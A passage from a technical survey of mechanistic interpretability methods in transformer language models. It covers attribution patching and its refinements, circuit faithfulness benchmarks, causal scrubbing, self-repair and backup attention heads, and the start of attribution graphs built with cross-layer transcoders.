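The softmax is almost flat at the clean value because the share can hardly rise further. Its slope there is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. The real change is −0.88, more than 40 times as large. Researchers call such attention saturated. A ReLU that is off on the clean prompt causes the same problem, since its gradient is exactly zero even if the patch would switch it on.

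Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, an older method for attributing a network's output to its inputs. They take gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs and average them. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

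where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. They call the method EAP-IG and use five steps.

The table applies the same idea to the attention example, moving the score difference from −2 to 6 in five equal steps.

| Method | Slope used | Change in attention share |
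|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0025, at a difference of 6 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.097, the average at −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6 | −0.78 |
| Real patch | none | −0.88 |

EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its metric, but EAP can't. The KL divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG included that edge. On IOI, both methods' circuits levelled off at around 60% of the model's performance when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patches soon exceeded 80%. EAP-IG did better than EAP mainly because it was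 more likely to pick out the few most important edges. Its estimates weren't consistently closer to the real effects.

### Finding the parts that attribution misses

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, consider much larger searches. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. They suggest using attribution patching to make a shortlist, then actually patching the items on it. This second step reveals any item that attribution overrated, but not an important neuron that was left off the shortlist. Their method, AtP\*, is meant to prevent such omissions in two ways.

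To handle saturated attention, it puts the corrupted query or key into the clean run, recalculates the attention shares exactly instead of approximating the softmax, and uses gradients only for the steps after that. In the example above, this gives the correct change of −0.88 in the attention share. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other problem is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1 directly but lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by just 10%, it becomes −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When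 it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, only the direct effect of 1 remains.

In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative that didn't use gradients, and AtP\* improved on it. Most of the gain for attention heads came from recalculating the softmax. Blocking layers helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tended to differ between prompts.

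They also proposed checking for missed components by patching random subsets of those outside the shortlist. If the results hardly depend on whether a given component is in the subset, its effect is probably small. The check gives a statistical upper limit on the missed effects, though it assumes the effects of separate patches roughly add up.

### How the methods compare

Until 2025, most papers tested new methods on their own choice of tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to make methods easier to compare. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

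The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. The scale works like the one for a single patch, so 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference.

$f$ can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures. One increases with $f$ and suits researchers looking for the parts that help with a task. The other measures how far $f$ is from 1 in either direction, for those who want to explain everything the model does on the task. Both measures combine results for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so a method can't do well just because it works at one size.

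The table gives some results on the distance measure, where lower is better. The science questions are from the harder of two sets.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

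EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Patching each edge was excellent on GPT-2 small but much worse on Qwen, even though it measures each edge exactly. It also did badly on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It scored 0.28 for separating the circuit's edges from the rest, compared with 0.44 for random edges and 0.71 for EAP-IG. The team used fewer examples for edge patching because it is slow, which may account for some of the gap. They also point out that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

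In late 2025, researchers competed on the same benchmark in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective strategies combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

The comparison didn't include ACDC, and it gives little information about very small circuits, which people have the most hope of understanding. The benchmark weights each range of circuit sizes by the share of the graph it spans, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges contribute only about a twentieth of the total score. ACDC can be much better at small sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges on a copying task. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, where the circuits had about 3% of the edges, ACDC's gave the right answer 88% of the time and EAP-IG's only 2%. EAP-IG scores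 each edge separately, so its top edges may not join up into working paths.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Agreement with a known circuit was a poor substitute for testing what a circuit does. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for two tasks, naming the country for a capital city and naming the category for a thing (diamonds are gems). The circuits overlapped substantially, sharing 58% of the nodes found in either one. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task.

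Researchers generally want a circuit to have three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when everything outside it is ablated.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every part that the model uses for the task, including parts that do harm or that matter only when others fail.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If a model has two heads, A and B, and either can produce the answer, a circuit with only A is faithful. Removing A from both the model and the circuit would show that the circuit is incomplete, because the model would still answer correctly and the circuit wouldn't.

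Wang and colleagues used this idea in their test for completeness. For any set $K$ of components in the circuit, the circuit without $K$ should behave like the full model without $K$:

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K),$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model. Their test for minimality also uses such sets. In a circuit that contains both A and B, B matters only once A is gone, so Wang and colleagues count a component as necessary if its removal makes a difference after the removal of some other set.

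Checking every set of heads is impossible in practice, because the 26 heads in the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Hanna and colleagues also note that it isn't clear how to choose a sensible random sample of ablations. Many later papers report faithfulness but don't test completeness, and for minimality they report the number of edges, which is a much weaker test.

### Causal scrubbing

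These three properties concern which parts belong in a circuit. To test claims about what those parts compute, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. A researcher states which inputs should be equivalent for a component, then replaces the component's activation with one from an equivalent input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

In the earlier example, a network adds three numbers and supposedly stores the sum of the first two in one component. For the input 1, 2 and 4, a researcher can replace that component's activation with one from a run on 3, 0 and 9, since 1 + 2 and 3 + 0 are both 3. The network should still output 7. If the component also carried information about the third number that affected the output, the replacement would probably make the answer wrong. In a full test, the researcher makes such replacements throughout the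 network, and replaces anything irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value from a random input.

Causal scrubbing is good at exposing hypotheses that leave out something important, but a wrong hypothesis can still pass. If the component actually stored the first two numbers separately and a later layer added them, the replacement would supply 3 and 0, and the output would still be 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. The interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues would also give the expected answer whether the component stored the sum or the separate numbers. Distinguishing the two would require patching inside the component or reading its weights.

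### How the test changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what researchers put in place of the parts outside the circuit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They also warned that an average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

A circuit's measured accuracy can change greatly depending on what replaces the activations outside it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits from five Pythia models. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt as replacements, the circuits from the four larger models had average accuracies between 88% and 96%. With averages over corrupted prompts, accuracy fell to between 14% and 68% across the five models. With zeros, circuits from the larger models were close to chance.

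All three tests used the same circuits and task, so no single figure shows how much of the behaviour a circuit explains. Using corrupted prompts matches how ACDC found the circuits, and it preserves everything the original and corrupted prompts have in common. The circuit therefore has to supply only the difference between them, while the rest of the model still provides general support.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate edges or whole components. A strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected. Many studies use a looser test that keeps every edge leaving a component if the search selected at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried both tests on the edges that ACDC had found under all their conditions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the looser test. They recommend treating the looser test's result as an upper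 bound.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues applied formal hypothesis tests to published circuits. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many of these circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. They also cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showing that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs. Researchers chose most of these circuits for their average performance, so failures on stricter tests aren't surprising. But they mean that a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit explains what the model does on every prompt of a given type.

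### More than one circuit can pass

Hanna and colleagues suggested that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". If so, stricter tests would eventually narrow the candidates to one circuit.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network's behavior has only one valid explanation, using networks that were trained to compute simple logical functions and were small enough to check exhaustively. They tried the two usual strategies. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, they got several circuits that made no errors and several interpretations of the same circuit. When they proposed an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched the same network under causal interventions. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the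 network.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a mechanism from an explanation that passed the tests, because if two incompatible algorithms both pass, the tests can't show which one the network uses. However, the networks were tiny and their tasks had very few possible inputs. A language model's behaviour on varied text could rule out more explanations, but there are also far more candidate explanations for a model that large.

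### 75 circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained language models. They gave each model five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. Induction heads can solve this task, and the rule is the same whichever words appear.

The experiment varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. It used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each condition, Bayat Makou and colleagues drew three sets of words and ran ACDC on each set in all five models, which gave 75 circuits.

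The differences between circuits from different frequency bands were small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weaker evidence than they first seemed that the models handle rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. But in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.39 (shared edges divided by all edges in either), compared with 0.37 for different bands. Only about a quarter of the edges for a band appeared in all three of its circuits.

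Circuits with different edges behaved similarly. In the four larger models, a circuit's accuracy on other bands was on average only 2 or 3 percentage points lower than on its own. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% or more of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, without using the circuits. The model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. They call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

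A test that never finds real differences would give the same result, so the researchers built a case where the mechanisms did differ. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. They then repeated the search and comparisons.

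| | Copying, different word frequencies | Copying or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | 88% to 96% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on other conditions | 86% to 95% | 58% |

The word-frequency accuracies are averages over the four larger models. In the two-rule task, the correct answer competes with the other rule's answer, so 58% is only slightly better than guessing. This control makes the main result much more convincing, although telling apart two rules built to use different parts is easier than detecting a subtle difference inside a language model.

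In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits' size, since the circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the gap appeared in the same direction only in the smallest model, which supports their explanation. Even so, some edges that ACDC discarded for common words evidently help with rare ones.

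### What a subgraph can show about a mechanism

Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could fit one network, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues found several subgraphs in Pythia that seem to contain the same algorithm. Two people who ran ACDC on Pythia might therefore find different subgraphs and still both be right that the model copies words with induction heads.

It is also unclear how much of the variation comes from the models. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs can perform the task, or the model really has several independent pathways. Their evidence directly supports the first two and is only consistent with the third. To establish the third, researchers would have to ablate several complete circuits in the same model and test whether it can still perform the task with any one of them intact.

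In the meantime, they recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Anyone who thinks two conditions use different mechanisms should also test each circuit on the other condition. These steps help with an unstable search, but they can't show which algorithm the edges implement.

Matching diagrams can also mislead. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the same IOI heads can carry different signals depending on the prompt's wording. A graph of heads and edges would look the same in both cases. Automatic searches find the edges but not what passes along them, so people still have to interpret each part. Circuits made of more specific features might remove some of this ambiguity, but Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test any, and their circuits also ignored differences between token positions.

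They did use the weights to check their interpretation. In the four larger models, heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were much more likely than others to belong to the part of the circuit found in every condition, and in the largest model all 25 such heads did. Measured from the weights, K-composition with previous-token heads in earlier layers was also stronger for these heads than for others in the same layers, as the account of induction in two-layer models predicts. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the list of edges alone, but the researchers knew what to look for because Elhage and colleagues had already worked out the algorithm in a much smaller model.

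## Self-repair and backup heads when components are removed

Removing a component can change a model's output by less than the component normally contributes, because other components can make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and the intact model gives "Mary" a logit 2.57 higher than "John". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the outputs of all three heads to zero, the difference fell by only 0.28. Other heads had made up for most of the loss, including the eight that Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers.

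Gong and colleagues also removed the backups, both alone and together with the name movers. The table shows how far the logit difference fell.

| Heads removed | Sum of the effects of removing each head alone | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone would make it seem unimportant. Removing both reduces the logit difference by almost twice as much as the single-head results predict, though about half of the original difference remains.

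### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit through the residual stream. Researchers can measure it by removing the component while holding the outputs of all later components at their original values. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how later components respond to the removal.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The invented figures below show one way this could happen.

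| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | Head removed, the rest held fixed | Head removed, the rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A later head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A later MLP layer | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10.4 | 9.9 | 10.2 |

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here the logit changes by −0.2 and the direct effect by −0.5, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

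Neither effect fully measures a head's importance. A head early in a circuit may add nothing directly to the logits but have a large total effect because later heads depend on it. The name movers have a large direct effect but a small total effect, because other heads compensate when they are removed. In the intact model, they directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference. After Gong and colleagues removed them, the contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The documented backups supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads.

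### How much of the loss later layers make up

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts to test recall of facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the final position with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first.

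McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because the removal should also harm later layers that use its output. The total effect was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers also contributed to the recovery, because they normally lowered the logit of the leading token and lowered it less after the ablation.

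Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was also fairly predictable there. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the attention layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance. The two had little relationship in early layers, because those layers have almost no direct effect to restore.

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single heads while running models on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens and repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, among others. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair.

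The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the effect of removal was not clearly related to the direct effect. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. Therefore, no single correction factor could convert ablation results into direct effects.

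Rushing and Nanda think this is less serious for circuit discovery than it sounds. Researchers mostly need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a reduced effect may stand out. But components near the cutoff could be misclassified. On a narrow task such as IOI, where the model compensated for about 90% of the name movers' direct contribution, the remaining effect can be very small.

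### Normalization can restore a logit by itself

Some self-repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream's length. If removing a head shortens the stream, the model divides by less, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor afterwards. If nothing else changes, the correct token's logit changes by

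$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

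Removing a component tends to shorten the residual stream vector because components that favour the same token write in similar directions. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the normalization divisor fell on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. In another case, setting a last-layer head's output to zero raised the correct token's logit on some tokens where the head had contributed positively to it. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel in this model, so only normalization could have compensated for the missing head.

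Across many layers, normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They suggest either holding the normalization divisor fixed during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation. Their result also suggests that the common practice of treating the divisor as a constant when reading weights can be misleading.

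### Neurons that stop erasing

Removing a component can also stop later components from counteracting it. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the head's direct effect was 1 and no other component has replaced it.

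McGrath and colleagues had seen this pattern in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to small numbers of neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases where the head mattered most.

The neurons that compensated for the missing head differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that partly cancelled, so a short list of erasing neurons explains only part of the self-repair.

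### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads counteract other heads in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

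McDougall and colleagues could read most of this from the weights. They represented each token in the context by the output of the first MLP layer rather than the raw embedding. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token would, through the OV circuit, put that token among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a model about to predict that token. In 95.7% of cases, the best-matching key belonged to the same token.

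They then checked this account on ordinary text by keeping only the part of the head's output that lowers the attended token's logit, and only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. That is an unusually full explanation of a head in a 12-layer model with MLPs, although it doesn't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

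Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head only suppresses tokens that the model is already predicting. In the IOI task, removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later attention heads. This helps explain why the eight backups supplied only about half of the compensation in Gong and colleagues' measurements.

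The backup name movers, by contrast, attend to "Mary" less while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are removed. Because they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, this extra attention helps restore the answer.

### Why self-repair arises

A language model in normal use never has a head removed, so backup heads seem to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations and so favors models with substitutes. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it, so self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, though dropout may still encourage backups.

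McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favour redundancy in much the same way. They had no direct evidence for this "natural dropout".

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that many cases of self-repair may be side effects of other mechanisms. Normalization has other purposes, and so does copy suppression, which corrects overconfident predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so.

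Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference as a possible explanation for backup heads. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If several heads can move a name, the first to do so also leaves a signal that the name has been moved. When researchers remove that head, the signal is missing, and a later head moves the name instead.

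On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model, so they aren't purely spare parts. They also began moving names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads contribute less when researchers add each head's own output to its input, as if the task were already complete. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, which makes the large effects of removing induction heads easier to trust.

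Recent work suggests that layers in many models routinely erase part of the previous layer's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, this pattern developed during pretraining.

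Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's output before the next layer read it. The next layer's correction grew when they strengthened the output and shrank when they weakened it. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. A layer that corrects its predecessor in ordinary use would produce some self-repair without any special backup mechanism. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups, and they caution that the repair after full removal may have a separate cause.

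### Searching for backups after removing the primary heads

An ordinary circuit search can miss a backup because the backup does little until another head has gone. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), therefore starts with a set of primary heads $\mathcal S$ that the researcher supplies. It measures the effect of removing each other head twice, once in the intact model and once with $\mathcal S$ already removed. If $z_M$ stands for the model's logits after removing the heads in $M$, the two effects of head $u$ are

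$$\delta_u = z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|\mathcal S} = z_{\mathcal S} - z_{\mathcal S \cup \{u\}},$$

and its score is $\mathcal E(\delta_{u|\mathcal S}) - \mathcal E(\delta_u)$. The function $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal E(v) = \mathbb E\!\left[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\mathbb E$ is an average over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit scores zero, since it wouldn't change the model's predictions. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

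Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on an intact model can't identify a dormant backup. Their argument uses an example equivalent to a model whose output is

$$q + (1-q)\,b ,$$

where $q$ is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is absent, and $b$ is the backup's activation. An irrelevant component $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. Both $b$ and $n$ are normally 1, and removing either sets it to 0.

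| Also removed | Output with the primary present | Output with the primary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The backup | 1 | 0 |
| The irrelevant component | 1 | 1 |

In the intact model, the backup and the irrelevant component have the same activation, and removing either one has no effect. Their gradients are also zero, because $b$ is multiplied by $1-q$. Any score based only on these three quantities must rank them equally, whereas CoAx separates them. The proof doesn't rule out distinguishing them by other evidence, such as whether two heads tend to be active together. It also doesn't rule out reading the weights, since anyone who could read the formula would see what $b$ does.

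### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on the IOI circuit by ranking the 141 heads other than the name movers. They used the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) to measure how well the ranking separated the eight documented backup heads from the rest.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with gradients blocked layer by layer, intact model | 0.665 |
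| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx, the growth in effect between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Gong and colleagues got 0.938 when they took the same kind of difference with AtP\* scores. CoAx's top eight heads included only four of the documented backups, but some of the other four may also be backups, since much of the compensation comes from undocumented heads.

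Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently damaging ablation would bring out the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40. They also held the normalization statistics fixed to rule out rescaling, and the ROC-AUC for the real name movers rose to 0.983. These controls are good evidence that the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

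The heads CoAx selects also do some of the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead.

To test completeness, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and compared how much the full model and the circuit each lost. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with CoAx's top eight heads. It was smallest, at 0.18, with heads chosen only for their effect after the name movers were removed, though that ranking was much worse at finding the backups. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a search has found the right heads.

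The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed a primary set of the four strongest induction heads, together with ten more heads that CoAx chose, in each of eight models from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But CoAx beat simply choosing the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models, and AtP\* scores from the intact model did slightly better on average. Induction may be a poor test of dormant backups if, as Rushing and Nanda suspect, later heads rarely repair it.

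CoAx also can't find the primary heads itself. For an unfamiliar behaviour, a researcher would first have to find them by another method, and self-repair could already have hidden some of them. CoAx tolerates an incomplete list, since supplying just one of the three name movers still gave 0.94. But adding four unrelated heads to all three reduced the result to 0.74.

### Whether weights could reveal a dormant backup

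The IOI backup heads can be partly detected in the intact model. From the final position, they give "Mary" an average of 19% of their attention, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention gives a ROC-AUC of 0.96, higher than CoAx. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93. Neither ranking requires removing any heads, but the first requires knowing what a name mover does, and the second requires knowing which heads are the name movers.

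A backup head that stays inactive on every prompt researchers try would be harder to find, but they could still examine its weights. Elhelo and Geva's method, for example, finds heads whose OV matrices copy names, whether or not those heads attend to a name in the test prompts. This could produce a list of possible backups, but it wouldn't show which of them become active when another head is removed.

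Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for such connections in GPT-2 small. Each head writes to a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream, and later heads form their queries from 64-dimensional parts of their own. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the overlap by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i ,$$

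where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matching directions in the two subspaces. The sum is 0 if they share nothing and 64 if they are identical. One S-inhibition head had some of the strongest query connections in the model, and these led to a name mover and to two of the backups.

A researcher who had already found the name mover could use this overlap to identify the other two heads as possible substitutes. But the overlap doesn't show which head acts first, and the labels came from Wang and colleagues' experiments on the running model.

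A broader approach is to group heads by their connections and remove a whole group, so that a substitute in the same group can't hide the effect. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a generalized composition score to rate every possible connection between components from the weights alone. One of the resulting groups contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers. Removing this group eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. But the third name mover fell outside it, so a group based on weights can miss part of a mechanism. The map also doesn't show which of the possible connections the model uses on a given input.

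The most direct evidence on why the backups are inactive in the intact model comes from McDougall and colleagues, who multiplied the OV matrices of the name movers by the QK matrices of later heads. The products indicated that copying a name would reduce the backups' attention to it, which keeps them inactive. However, the researchers already knew which heads to examine, and the products explained only part of the mechanism. When they removed the direction that promotes "Mary" from the signal reaching the backups, most of the backups responded to the ablation much as before. Something else in the name movers' output must control them, and the researchers did not identify it.

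Researchers can therefore use weights to identify heads that might serve as backups, but none of these studies has predicted an unknown backup from weights and then confirmed it by ablation. Liu and Chen's models had added pathways that were inactive on every test prompt. Researchers could similarly build in a backup that is inactive on the test prompts and see whether someone given only the weights can find it.

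## Attribution graphs that explain one prompt at a time

When a circuit is made of whole heads and MLP layers, people still have to work out what information passes between them. An attribution graph uses much narrower units. Its nodes are the features active on a single prompt, such as a feature for Texas, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output. Anthropic researchers described the method in *Circuit Tracing* in 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

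### A substitute for the MLP layers

MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing features through a transformer, because a feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this. A transcoder feature has one set of weights for reading the layer's input, another for writing its output, and a single nonlinear function in between.

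The Anthropic team used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the approximate MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

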